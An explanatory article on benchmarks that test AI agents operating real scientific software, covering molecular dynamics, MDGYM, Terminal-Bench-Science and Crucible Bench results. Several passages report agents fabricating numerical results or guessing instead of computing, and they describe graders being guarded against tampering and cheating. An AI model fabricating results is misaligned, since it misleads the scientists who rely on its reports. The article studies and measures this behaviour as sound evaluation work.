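# Testing AI for science on real scientific software

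## What it means to test AI on real scientific software

Researchers in chemistry, physics, biology and engineering do much of their work with computer programs, and they increasingly let language models operate those programs. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed scoring method, measure how well the models do this. A benchmark can consist of written questions about science, or it can give the model the simulators, analysis programs and instruments that scientists use and score the results. Benchmarks that run the real programs take more work to build and more time and money to grade, and the people who build them disagree about when the extra effort is worthwhile.

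### The parts of a test

An *agent* is a language model that works in steps. At each step, it runs code or calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The *harness* is the program around the model that gives it those tools, passes messages and manages its steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

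The harness can change a score substantially. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked agents to rerun the code released with published papers. In December 2025 the team that keeps the benchmark's leaderboard reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own harness and 78% in Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in the team's harness than in Claude Code, and the team could only guess why.

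A *task* is one problem with fixed inputs and a stated criterion of success. It often runs inside a *container*, a sealed software environment that holds a program and the exact versions of everything it depends on, so that it behaves the same on any machine. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) graded the same AI-written solutions under two sets of numerical libraries and found that, for each model, 7 to 9 of 287 solutions would otherwise have failed only because of a version mismatch. Isolation also stops an agent from tampering with the test, which is one reason Siegel and colleagues gave every task its own virtual machine. But isolation doesn't protect a task from changes to outside resources it relies on. One CORE-Bench task became impossible when the web address of its dataset stopped working.

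The *grader* decides whether a result is correct. It can be a program, another language model or a person. Programs are fast and consistent, but they tend to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Language models handle free-form work better, but their grades vary from run to run, so someone has to check them against the grades of human experts, who are slow and expensive.

For a numerical result, the grader usually compares the agent's value with a *reference answer* that the benchmark's builders obtained beforehand, and accepts the value if the difference is within a *tolerance*. The tolerance may be a fixed percentage, such as the 5% that *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) allows for molecular simulations. Siegel and colleagues instead reran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any value inside the 95% prediction interval of the three results. When the three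 runs agreed exactly, the interval had no width, so in some tasks a harmless rounding difference counted as a failure.

### What the programs compute

Three kinds of simulation come up again and again in these benchmarks.

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move. The program starts with the position and velocity of every atom and computes the force on each one from a force field, a formula for the energy of the whole arrangement. It then moves all the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) and repeats the process many thousands or millions of times. The output is a trajectory, a record of the atoms' positions over time, from which researchers work out densities, viscosities or diffusion rates. GROMACS and LAMMPS are two widely used molecular dynamics programs.

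Density functional theory computes the arrangement of electrons in a molecule or crystal. Given the positions of the nuclei, a program searches for the distribution of electrons with the lowest energy, then uses it to calculate the energy of the structure, the forces on the atoms, and properties such as whether a material conducts electricity. Tracking every electron separately would take far too much computation, so the method works with their density, one number at each point in space. This introduces a term in the energy that nobody knows exactly, and different approximations to it give different results.

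Computational fluid dynamics treats a gas or liquid as continuous. It divides the space around a wing or inside a pipe into small cells and solves equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy to find the pressure and velocity in each cell. Engineers use the results to predict drag, mixing or heat transfer. Smaller cells usually give more accurate results but take longer to compute.

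In all three, a program with a bad setting will often finish normally and print a wrong result. This is a *silent error*, and much of the argument about how to test agents concerns errors of this kind.

### One quantity, tested six ways

Take the question of how fast water molecules diffuse. In liquid water each molecule wanders at random, jostled by its neighbours. Average the square of the distance that many molecules have moved and, after a brief initial period, this mean squared displacement grows in proportion to time:

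$$\langle |\mathbf{r}(t)-\mathbf{r}(0)|^2 \rangle = 6Dt$$

Here **r** is a molecule's position, *t* is time and *D* is the self-diffusion coefficient. The formula is the Einstein relation, which the GROMACS manual page *Mean Square Displacement* illustrates with water. At room temperature, water's *D* is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second, so after a nanosecond a typical molecule is about 3.7 nanometres from its starting point, roughly a dozen times its own width.

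One way to test a model is to ask it an exam question. For example, if the mean squared displacement of water molecules grows by 13.8 square nanometres per nanosecond, what is the diffusion coefficient, *D*? To answer, the model has to know that *D* is one sixth of that rate and do the division. If the question only asks for the diffusion coefficient of water, the model can recall it from a textbook. *MDAgent2* (2026) includes one set of such questions on the theory of molecular dynamics and another on LAMMPS command syntax, and keeps both separate from a third set in which the model writes scripts. Exam questions take little effort to grade, but they don't test any of the decisions that go into producing the number.

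**As an input file that nobody runs.** Now the agent must choose a time step, a way to hold the temperature steady and a run length, and a grader reads the file. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, had a language model check simulation scripts against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the time step equals one femtosecond. One of their tasks was this same displacement calculation, for lithium ions in a liquid electrolyte. Their time-step example shows how reading a script can catch errors that running it may not reveal. If the instructions ask for 2 femtoseconds and the agent sets 1, the run is slower but still valid. At 10 the simulation crashes, and at 3 it finishes but the physics is wrong. Park and colleagues hold that only inspecting the script can catch such silent errors. That is slightly too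 strong, because a wrong result may reveal the error when there is a reference answer, but a researcher doing new work has none. Reading can't establish whether the file runs, whether the simulated water reaches equilibrium, or whether the agent can get a value of *D* from the output.

**As a mock tool.** Suppose the harness offers a function named "run simulation" that returns 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ whatever the agent asks for. This tests whether the agent picks the right tool, fills in its arguments and carries the value and its units into the answer. An agent that requests a 10-femtosecond step, or water at the wrong temperature, gets the same correct number as a competent one. (Artificial worlds such as DiscoveryWorld do respond to what the agent does, but by rules that their designers made up.)

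**As the analysis of a stored simulation.** Here somebody has run GROMACS in advance, and every agent receives the same trajectory. This is *precomputation*, and it leaves a good deal to get wrong. The command described in GROMACS's *gmx msd* fits a straight line to the displacement curve, by default from 10% to 90% of its length, and the result is accurate only if the curve is straight over that stretch. The size of the simulated box matters too. Simulators repeat a small box endlessly in all directions, which slows the molecules down, and the standard correction is

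$$D(L) = D_\infty - 2.837\,\frac{k_B T}{6\pi\eta L}$$

where *L* is the length of the box's edge, η the viscosity, *T* the temperature, *k*<sub>B</sub> Boltzmann's constant and *D*<sub>∞</sub> the value for an infinitely large box. In *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy* (2025), a box of 126 molecules gave 1.7 to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ before the correction and 2.1 to 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ after it. An agent that forgot this step would land almost a fifth too low, far outside a 5% tolerance. And if the benchmark's builders forgot it, the careful agent would fail.

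*Diffusion constant, viscosity and size effects*, a student exercise for the simulation program CP2K, shows why people precompute simulations. Students get stored trajectories for 64, 128 and 256 molecules and simulate only the 32-molecule box themselves, which may take until the next day. Precomputation removes that wait, along with everything that can go wrong in setting up and running the simulation.

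**As a full run in GROMACS**, the task requires the agent to build the box, equilibrate it, run the simulation, analyse the trajectory and report *D*. Such a chain of dependent steps is a *workflow*, and a mistake in any step makes the result unreliable. Each simulation in *OrthoBoXY* (2023) covered 10 nanoseconds in five million steps of 2 femtoseconds. *When Theory Meets Experiment* (Paschek, Busch and colleagues, 2024) used the method from that work and got 2.299 × 10⁻⁹ for the TIP4P/2005 water model, which is very close to the measured value.

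The choice of water model affects the simulated diffusion coefficient of water more than almost anything else. *In silico simulations of erythrocyte aquaporins with quantitative in vitro validation* reports 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s with TIP4P/2005 and 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ with TIP3P, a very common model. Across the models surveyed in *Getting the intermolecular forces correct*, the values range from 1.21 to 7.7 × 10⁻⁹. GROMACS will complete a run with a poor model without reporting an error. A task that asks for the diffusion coefficient from a simulation therefore has no single right answer unless its builders name the model. If they name TIP3P, the reference answer will be correct for TIP3P but two and a half times the real value for water. Such a task tests whether the agent can carry out a simulation, but not whether it can judge how well the model represents real water.

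**As a laboratory measurement.** Nuclear magnetic resonance can measure diffusion directly. A magnetic field that varies across the sample marks the nuclei by position, and the signal weakens as the molecules move. This is the only version of the task in which the answer comes from water itself. The agent would have to calibrate the instrument, hold the temperature steady and recognise a bad signal, and a person would probably have to fill the sample tube. The measurement would not show individual molecules, and a laboratory cannot reset itself for a thousand attempts overnight. Few benchmarks include laboratory work. AILA, which Kumar and colleagues list among earlier work, tested language models on a live atomic force microscope, an instrument that scans a surface with a fine tip.

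### Where the field stood in 2024

Four benchmarks from 2024 mark the starting point, and they sit at different places along this sequence.

LAB-Bench contains more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about practical biology, covering papers, databases, laboratory protocols and DNA sequences. Its makers later described the multiple-choice format as a compromise to make grading easy, and noted that models had come close to the maximum score on parts of the benchmark (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, *LABBench2*, 2026).

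*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) split 80 research problems into 338 smaller coding problems. The best model solved 4.6% of the full problems, or 12.3% with background notes written by scientists. By August 2026, the best model Hu and colleagues tested solved 92% with the notes, on a version whose errors they had corrected.

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drew 102 tasks from 44 published papers. Each task requires a complete program, which the grader then runs. The best agent solved 32.4% of the tasks unaided. The top score on its leaderboard was still 33% in April 2026, but the newest models listed there dated from August 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems.

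CORE-Bench has 270 tasks based on 90 papers, at three levels of difficulty. The agent receives the code's stored output at the easiest level and has to install and run everything itself at the hardest. The best agent initially scored 21% at the hardest level. In December 2025, Opus 4.5 reached 95% with Claude Code and corrected grading, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

ScienceAgentBench and CORE-Bench ran real research code, but they favored lightweight programs. CORE-Bench took only code that finished within 45 minutes, and ScienceAgentBench dropped four candidate tasks because the programs ran too long or were hard to install. SciCode's reference solutions relied on general-purpose Python libraries. These choices were sensible for a first benchmark, but they tended to exclude large simulators, which are slow and awkward to install.

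### Three views and four disputes

Some researchers now want tests to run the real software from start to finish and have a program check the result. Others think developers can learn most of what they need to know from cheaper *substitute tasks*, meaning questions, mock tools, artificial worlds or simple scoring formulas. Still others think a correct final value is not enough, and want graders to judge all the evidence an agent produces.

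Researchers disagree about whether an agent that does well on a substitute for a scientific program will also do well with the real one. They also disagree about how a grader can know that the agent ran the calculation it reports, and about how far to trust reference answers produced by fallible people and programs. Another disagreement is over how much computing a test should require, since only a few laboratories may be able to run one that needs days of computing for each attempt.

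## The case for running real simulations and checking the numbers

Researchers who want tests to run the real software point out that a simulation can go wrong without producing an error. When a sorting function is faulty, a test fails or the program stops with a message that points to the faulty line, and a coding agent can read the message and try again. Kumar and colleagues argue that molecular dynamics gives an agent much less feedback. If the agent picks a force field that doesn't suit the material, GROMACS or LAMMPS will usually run to the end anyway and write output in the normal format. The mistake is also hard to spot in the result because the density of a new polymer, unlike the correct order of a list, is unknown until someone measures or simulates it.

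On this view, a benchmark can't distinguish a competent agent from one that produces plausible nonsense if it only contains questions or only checks that a program finished. The agent has to run the simulation, and the grader has to compare the physical quantity the agent reports with a value that a competent person obtained.

### What goes wrong without an error message

A valid simulation has to meet several conditions that the software doesn't enforce. For example, the time step has to be short enough, but one that is slightly too long can run without causing a crash. The bond between oxygen and hydrogen vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds, and the program has to take several steps per vibration to follow it. In practice, the steps have to be about 1 femtosecond unless the program holds the bond lengths fixed.

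Temperature control can also go wrong unnoticed. A thermostat, the part of the program that adds or removes kinetic energy, needs a setting for how strongly it acts. GROMACS accepts a setting that is too strong, which suppresses the system's natural fluctuations and distorts how molecules move, or one that is too weak, so that the system never reaches a steady state within the run.

Even when a simulation is sound, the analysis can produce a wrong answer. To find the temperature at which a polymer turns glassy, a researcher plots density against temperature, fits one straight line to the cold end and another to the hot end, and reads off where the lines cross. Fitting over a different range of temperatures moves the crossing point, and the software doesn't indicate which range is right.

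Work in other fields suggests that language models make errors of this kind often. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports that AI-written simulation code failed silently in 42% of 134 test cases from 12 scientific domains. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built computer models of production lines. In 216 of the runs, a gate checked that the model could be built and run, and it blocked none of them. Yet 30 models gave wrong answers, which were the only failures apart from attempts that hit a limit. Half of the 30 came from one mistake. The agent stopped two workstations for the operator's break but didn't stop the operator. A part on a machine when the break began therefore kept its operator, so the program counted the break as working time and reported that the operator was busy 94%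 of the time instead of the correct 88%.

Nobody would spot that error by looking at the number. Other silent errors are cruder. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes an AI system that sets up simulations of how the internal structure of materials changes. In one type of task, its input generator had used placeholder constants instead of the properties of copper.

A careful researcher might catch such mistakes by questioning the output, but agents have often failed to do so. In one electrodynamics task from *PRBench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce physics papers from start to finish, Codex wrote scripts that ran to completion without an error but produced no output. Agents in this position almost never traced the problem back to its cause. They typically accepted what they had, and in the worst cases made up the results.

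Running a program is not enough to establish that it is valid. In *Solver to System* (2026), a Gemini 3.7 agent had to judge whether a program that solves the wave equation was valid. The program contained an extra driving force that violated conservation laws. The agent ran it, found that the saved values matched the expected ones within tolerance, and declared the program valid. But the values it was testing came from the faulty program itself. An agent based on the older Gemini 2.5 correctly rejected another program because its values blew up, but never found the reversed sign that made the program wrong. Both cases support using a reference value that comes from outside the agent's own work.

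Some silent errors can be detected without a reference answer. In the factory study, eight checks on how a model behaves, such as whether parts vanish between stations or a worker stays busy while a station is stopped, flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors. The researchers wrote these checks knowing what had gone wrong, so the checks would probably catch a smaller share of new errors. The Judge Agent did much better, reducing silent failures from 42% to 1.5% with standard mathematical checks, including whether a problem has a unique and stable solution and whether the computed answer converges.

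Those checks suit problems where the equations are given and the risk is solving them badly. They can't show that a water model describes water poorly, because the program may solve that model's equations perfectly. Kumar and colleagues' argument is therefore too strong if it means that silent errors can't be detected without a reference answer. It is more convincing as an argument about benchmarks, because one comparison with a trusted number can catch a bad time step, a wrong force field or a mistaken analysis. The benchmark's builders don't have to predict which of these the agent will get wrong.

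### How MDGYM tests an agent

MDGYM puts this argument into practice with 169 problems for LAMMPS and GROMACS. Together they require 303 values of 95 different properties. Kumar and colleagues drew most of the starting examples from tutorials, published research and the two programs' own example files. They changed the simulated material, the conditions or the type of loading so that an agent couldn't simply run an existing example.

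The problems come in three levels of difficulty:

- The 57 easy problems ask for quantities that the program reports almost directly, such as temperature, pressure or energy per particle.
- The 55 medium problems need more processing of the output. An agent may have to count each atom's neighbours or track hydrogen bonds.
- The 57 hard problems need a special simulation or a further calculation. To find a material's stiffness, for example, the agent has to stretch the simulated sample and measure how the stress rises. The diffusion coefficient is also in this group.

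In one of the problems, the agent has to calculate the average potential energy per particle in polyethylene. It builds the material by repeating a 60-atom unit 17 times in one direction, 16 times in another and twice in the third, for a total of 32,640 atoms. The task description specifies the force field, a starting temperature of 300 kelvin, a time step of half a femtosecond and a run of 1,000 steps. The agent has to turn these specifications into a working LAMMPS script, run it and extract the average from the output.

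The polyethylene problem is also a compromise. Its description specifies the force field, the time step and the conditions of the run, which are the choices at the centre of the silent-error argument. It more or less has to, because otherwise two competent researchers could get different answers and the grader couldn't compare either with a single reference value. The problem therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a specified simulation correctly, but it is a much weaker test of whether the agent would have specified a good one.

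The software that administers the test has three layers. The agent layer starts Claude Code, Codex or another command-line agent and records each step it takes. The orchestration layer writes the prompt from a stored problem file, launches the agent and collects its answer, which the agent must save in a file with a fixed name and format. If the file is missing or unreadable, the score is zero. The validator layer compares each number in the file with the reference answer. Because the layers are separate, someone can add a new agent or simulation program without rewriting the rest.

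The benchmark's reference answers come from simulations that its creators ran, a method that may not be reliable. Under the 5% tolerance, an agent's answer is marked correct if it falls between 0.95 and 1.05 when the reference density is 1.00 gram per cubic centimetre. The margin allows for harmless differences between correct runs, which won't give identical averages if they start from different random velocities.

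Many problems ask for several quantities, and the score for a problem is the fraction that pass:

$$s = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k \in M} \mathbf{1}[\text{passed}(k)]$$

Here *M* is the set of quantities the problem asks for, |*M*| is how many there are, and the term in the sum is 1 for each quantity within tolerance and 0 for the others. An agent that gets the density and temperature right but the stiffness wrong scores two thirds. Kumar and colleagues call a problem solved only when *s* equals 1.

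An agent could earn partial credit for average temperature by copying the number from the task description, because when a thermostat holds a system at 300 kelvin, the average will be very close to 300. Average temperature is by far the most common quantity in the benchmark, with 87 of the 303 values. The researchers checked by hand for guessed answers and marked those attempts as failures.

Each attempt also has a time limit, in seconds:

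$$T = 300 + 3\,t_{\text{sim}}$$

where *t*<sub>sim</sub> is how long the reference simulation took. If the reference simulation took ten minutes, or 600 seconds, the agent gets 300 + 1,800 = 2,100 seconds, which is 35 minutes. The first five minutes are for reading the task and planning, and the rest allows about three full runs. The polyethylene prompt sets a limit of 3,450 seconds, which implies a reference run of seventeen and a half minutes. Short simulations leave little slack. When the reference run takes one minute, the agent has eight minutes for everything, including the time the model spends thinking and any runs that crash.

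To check that the problems were solvable as written, five human experts each simulated ten systems, half in GROMACS and half in LAMMPS. Of the 95 quantities they reported, 87 (92%) fell within 5% of the reference. Kumar and colleagues don't present this as a human baseline, and it would be a poor one because it counts individual quantities, while the agents' headline scores count whole problems. But the result suggests that even a perfect agent would not score 100%. If each quantity has a 92% chance of matching and a problem requires nearly two on average, an agent as good as these experts would fully solve about 85% of the problems.

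### What the agents got wrong

The runs took place between 25 April and 5 May 2026. Kumar and colleagues tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. They also ran two models with freely downloadable weights in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The table gives the number of problems each agent fully solved.

| Agent | Easy (57) | Medium (55) | Hard (57) |
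|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 12 (21%) | 4 (7%) | 2 (4%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 (21%) | 2 (4%) | 2 (4%) |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 1 (2%) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenHands, gpt-oss-20B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are rough because there are so few problems. The 95% confidence interval around the best score on easy problems runs from 12.5% to 33.3%. Partial credit adds little to the scores. Claude Code and Codex each earned 13.5 points on the easy problems, 12 of them from problems they solved completely.

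Most attempts failed before producing an answer to grade. On the easy problems, Claude Code tried to run a simulation in 84% of attempts, produced an answer in 33% and got everything right in 21%. For Codex, the figures were 98%, 37% and 21%. On the hard problems, they were 68%, 25% and 4% for Claude Code, and 60%, 24% and 4% for Codex.

When the agents extracted a number, it was right about one time in six on the hard problems and roughly six times in ten on the easy ones. Kumar and colleagues write that the extracted numbers were most often wrong, which is true only of the hard problems. On the easy problems, the agents' main difficulty was getting to an answer at all.

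The error counts are consistent with this. Syntax errors, commands the program couldn't interpret, made up 37% of the errors in Claude Code's failed attempts and 50% in Codex's. Among the errors GROMACS reported, the largest group (29%) were mismatches between the file that gives the atoms' positions and the file that lists the atoms and their bonds. In LAMMPS, 17.6% of errors came from badly specified force fields and 13.6% from "lost atoms", which fly out of the simulated box, often because the starting arrangement was unstable.

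The paper attributes these failures to a lack of physical understanding. Some may well come from that, but hardly any are silent. When the two files don't match, GROMACS doesn't start and prints the reason, and LAMMPS reports how many atoms it has lost. The analysis could hardly have found silent errors, because a language model sorted the errors from the programs' error messages.

A separate classification of whole attempts does catch silent errors, labeling an attempt "incorrect post-processing" whenever the simulation ran cleanly but the answer was wrong. The label is misleading because it would cover setup errors, such as an unsuitable thermostat setting, as well as a bad fit to good data.

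Silent errors are the reason for building MDGYM this way, but they can explain only a minority of the failures it recorded. Claude Code gave a wrong answer in about 12% of its attempts on easy problems and 21% on hard ones. Silent errors can account for no more than these, and possibly fewer, because some of the answers may have been guesses. They still matter, because an agent has to get past the error messages before it can make a mistake that produces none, and better agents get past them more often. The agents in the factory study, published in November 2026, seem to have reached that point, since every failure that didn't come from a limit was silent.

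The two weaker agents failed differently. Qwen3-Coder answered 58% of the easy problems but tried to run a simulation on only 23%, so it must have invented many of the numbers. Fabricated answers made up 46% of the errors in its failed attempts. On a written exam, it would have received credit for any guess that happened to be right. Giving up early accounted for 82% of gpt-oss-20B's errors.

It is unclear how much the time limit lowered the scores. On the easy problems, about half of Claude Code's attempts and three fifths of Codex's started a simulation but never delivered an answer, and some of these ran out of time. A researcher whose script crashed three times would normally try again. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may penalise agents that think longer before acting, and call for tests of its effect.

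### From one field to many

Molecular dynamics alone is a narrow basis for conclusions about science, but Terminal-Bench-Science applies the same principle across many fields. Its builders, led by researchers at Stanford University, had already made Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of coding agents. They objected on a Terminal-Bench project page from early 2026 that existing science benchmarks measured textbook knowledge or abstract skills such as proposing hypotheses, rather than whether an AI system could carry out the computations that research depends on.

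The same page gives another reason for realistic tests. AI companies train their models to do well on prominent benchmarks, so a benchmark influences what the next models can do. If scientists supply benchmark tasks from their own laboratories, the companies will work on what scientists need rather than on getting better at exam questions.

Terminal-Bench released version 0.1 of Terminal-Bench-Science in August 2026 with 70 tasks, chosen from 920 proposals. Terminal-Bench-Science lists 19 tasks from the life sciences, 17 from the physical sciences, 17 from mathematics, 9 from engineering and 8 from the Earth sciences. Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, describes some of them on its *Terminal-Bench-Science* page. In one, the agent must extend RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, to generate three-dimensional molecular shapes that respect given distances and angles. In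 another, it must locate a real crack in a structure with the help of a model based on Abaqus, an engineering simulator. In two others, it must use satellite images to sort 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain, and prove a theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

The benchmark covers more than simulation, but every task ends in something a program can check, such as a data file, a piece of code or a proof. The grading program runs in a separate environment from the agent, which makes it harder to tamper with. Before accepting a task, the organisers run a known solution through the grader to confirm that the task is solvable. They also run an agent that tries to cheat, to see whether it finds a shortcut.

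Each model attempts every task three times, for a total of 210 independent trials, and its score is the share that succeed. In the August results, Claude Opus 5 came first with 30.0%, or 63 successful trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 with 21.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, released at the end of May, scored 10.5%.

Those results went out of date within weeks. By late October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard with 68.1% on the same 70 tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 63.3%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page listed the same leaders in late November. The developers' own figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement and, for Anthropic's models, an Anthropic table reproduced by Vellum, a software company.

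| Model | Released in 2026 | Leaderboard | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 21.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 40.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 68.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 63.3% | – |

Most of the paired figures agree to within a few points, but Fable 5.1 scored almost 13 points higher in Anthropic's own setup than on the leaderboard. The leaderboard gives each score a margin of about 3 points either way, which is what 210 independent trials would produce. But three trials at the same task aren't independent, so the margin for a model's performance on new tasks of the same kind is larger, perhaps 5 or 6 points. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole 13-point gap, and a difference in harness or settings seems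 more probable.

The way tasks were selected may explain part of the jump from 30% to 68%. Reviewers kept only tasks that the best models of the time found difficult, which lowers those models' scores. For version 0.1, those models were Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If two equally good models each solved an independent random half of a large pool of tasks, and reviewers kept only the tasks the first one failed, the first would score zero and the second about 50%. The effect here must be smaller, because real models overlap far more in which tasks they solve and the reviewers' filter was much looser. It also can't be the main explanation for the jump, because other models that arrived in September had the same advantage and still did badly, including xAI's Grok 4.7, which scored 14.3%.

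So the August score of 30% is weak evidence of what share of scientific computing an agent could handle, because the organisers had picked hard tasks. The rise since then is better evidence, and it is a reason to be wary of MDGYM's 21%. MDGYM tested models older than any in the table above. Newer ones would probably do considerably better, but it is hard to guess how much better from results on a different set of tasks.

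Progress has also been uneven across fields. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80% of its trials in mathematics and 79% in the Earth sciences, compared with 60% in the life sciences and 59% in the physical sciences. These figures are rough because each field had only 8 to 19 tasks, and they depend on which tasks the organisers happened to accept as well as on what the model can do.

The deadline for submitting tasks to version 0.2 was 5 October 2026. The organisers plan to calibrate each release against the strongest models available at the time, so scores will probably start low again, and a drop between versions won't mean that the agents have got worse.

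## Chemistry toolkits, scientific code, desktop programs and instruments

A molecular dynamics researcher can do most of a study in GROMACS or LAMMPS, but a chemist making a new molecule needs many smaller programs, because designing it, planning its synthesis and reading its spectra each require different software. Other researchers spend their time repairing their group's code, using a desktop program or running an instrument. Benchmark builders have tried to test agents on all of this work the same way, by running the real tool and checking the result. Each time, they had to decide what the agent should submit and how a grader could tell whether it was right.

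### Crucible Bench

In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) present Crucible Bench, a set of 1,078 chemistry tasks released in November 2026. The tasks come from 18 published datasets and cover the stages of a project from designing a molecule to analyzing measurements of it. Agents work with 75 tools built on established chemistry software, such as PySCF for quantum chemistry and AiZynthFinder for planning syntheses. The tools are divided among seven isolated environments, one for each kind of work, such as synthesis (9 tools) and molecular design (21 tools). The agent's own code runs offline, and the agent cannot access the reference answers.

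A tool here is a function that runs the underlying program. To compute an energy, the agent specifies a structure, a charge and a method, and the environment runs PySCF and returns the result. The agent still has to choose a method that suits the molecule, but it doesn't have to write an input file, so it avoids most of the syntax errors that ended many attempts in MDGYM.

A separate program grades each of the 12 task families. The last column of the table gives the best average score among the 14 tested models.

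| Task family | Tasks | What the grader accepts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule | 163 | Meets every constraint, or correctly reports that none can | 0.632 |
| Plan a synthesis | 100 | One of up to ten routes is identical to the patent's | 0.310 |
| Choose reaction conditions | 150 | One of up to ten sets matches the record, with temperature within 10 °C | 0.453 |
| Predict a reaction's yield | 50 | Within 10 percentage points | 0.260 |
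| Turn a written procedure into a protocol | 100 | Partial credit for ingredients, amounts, conditions and steps | 0.715 |
| Optimize a reaction | 50 | Best yield tested, compared with random search | 0.464 |
| Compute molecular energies | 70 | Within 1 kcal/mol | 0.814 |
| Compute hydration energies or acidities | 70 | Within 1 kcal/mol or 1 pKa unit | 0.800 |
| Compute reaction barriers | 35 | Within 2 kcal/mol | 0.829 |
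| Run molecular dynamics workflows | 20 | Partial credit for checks on the output files | 0.648 |
| Identify a molecule from spectra | 150 | First candidate has the right atoms bonded in the right pattern | 0.587 |
| Interpret instrument data | 120 | Right crystal phases, or a value within tolerance | 0.700 |

Some of the low scores partly reflect strict grading. A synthesis route that would work gets no credit if it differs from the one in the patent, and both DeepSeek models lost more credit this way than by proposing unusable routes. Strict grading does not explain the low yield scores. The best model scored 0.26 on yield, the same as a program that answered 83% every time would.

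The more accurate methods in quantum chemistry take far longer to run, so an agent has to choose one that will finish within the time limit. The three families of quantum-chemical tasks allow 5, 10 or 30 minutes of computing, depending on difficulty. Only the time spent running calculations counts, so, unlike in MDGYM, a model is not penalized for thinking longer.

In one of these tasks, the model GLM-5.3 had ten minutes to find the energy difference between two forms of a molecule. It first ran some quick calculations, then timed a single run of CCSD(T), a very accurate but slow method, at 58 seconds. It used that timing to fit ten calculations into 573 of its 600 seconds and submitted −4.8 kcal/mol, close enough to the reference of −5.44. On a similar five-minute task, MiMo-V2.6-Flash requested two larger CCSD(T) calculations straight away, expecting each to take 30 to 90 seconds. Time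 ran out before either finished, so it had no computed energy and guessed +7.0. The reference was −4.8.

### Scoring a search for better reactions

The optimization tasks imitate a laboratory in which the agent chooses each experiment after seeing the last result. The environment draws on published screens, in which chemists had already measured the yield of hundreds of combinations of ingredients. When the agent requests an experiment, it gets back the measured yield for that combination. Its score is

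$$s = \frac{y - \bar{y}_{\text{rand}}}{y_{\max} - \bar{y}_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here *y* is the best yield among the combinations the agent tested, *y*<sub>max</sub> is the best yield in the whole screen, and *ȳ*<sub>rand</sub> is the expected best yield from the same number of random picks. The score is set to 0 if it would be negative or if the agent recommends a combination it never tested.

One screen had 264 combinations, and the agent could test 20. The best combination yielded 68.76%, and the expected best yield from 20 random picks was 52.54%. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0 because its choice yielded 49.16%, below the random baseline, although only ten combinations in the screen were better. The four best combinations all used a base that the agent had dropped after a single test gave a lower yield. Finding another combination with that base, which yields 60.0%, would have earned (60.0 − 52.54)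 / (68.76 − 52.54), or about 0.46.

The average scores are slightly inflated because no run can score below 0. Even random search would average more than 0, since there are no negative scores to cancel out its lucky runs.

Ling-3.0-Flash did best on the optimization tasks but came twelfth overall. Models that ranked higher overall tended to rank lower on optimization. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this to the choice of ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst and changes how it behaves. In most of the tasks on one type of reaction, the plain ligand triphenylphosphine had the highest average yield. The three models ranked highest overall usually began with more sophisticated ligands and rarely tested triphenylphosphine.

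### Wrong chemistry from tools that worked

GLM-5.3 had the best overall score, 0.545. Liu and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, not the leading closed models such as Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini, so the score doesn't show what the best agents could do in late 2026.

The researchers classified 9,587 answers that fell short of full marks. Of those from the simulation tasks, about 78% were numbers outside the tolerance. When agents failed on these tasks, they had usually reached an answer, often wrong by less than twice the tolerance, whereas most MDGYM attempts ended before there was an answer to grade.

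DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one such answer when it had to compute the energy barrier for a hydroxide ion displacing fluoride from a small molecule. Its three CCSD(T) calculations finished normally. But hydroxide's extra electron spreads far from the nuclei, and the agent had picked a *basis set*, the mathematical functions the program uses to build the electron cloud, with no functions that reach that far. It reported −12.7 kcal/mol, ten below the reference. The tool had listed a suitable basis set among its options, but the agent recognized the problem only after it had used the rest of its budget on other calculations.

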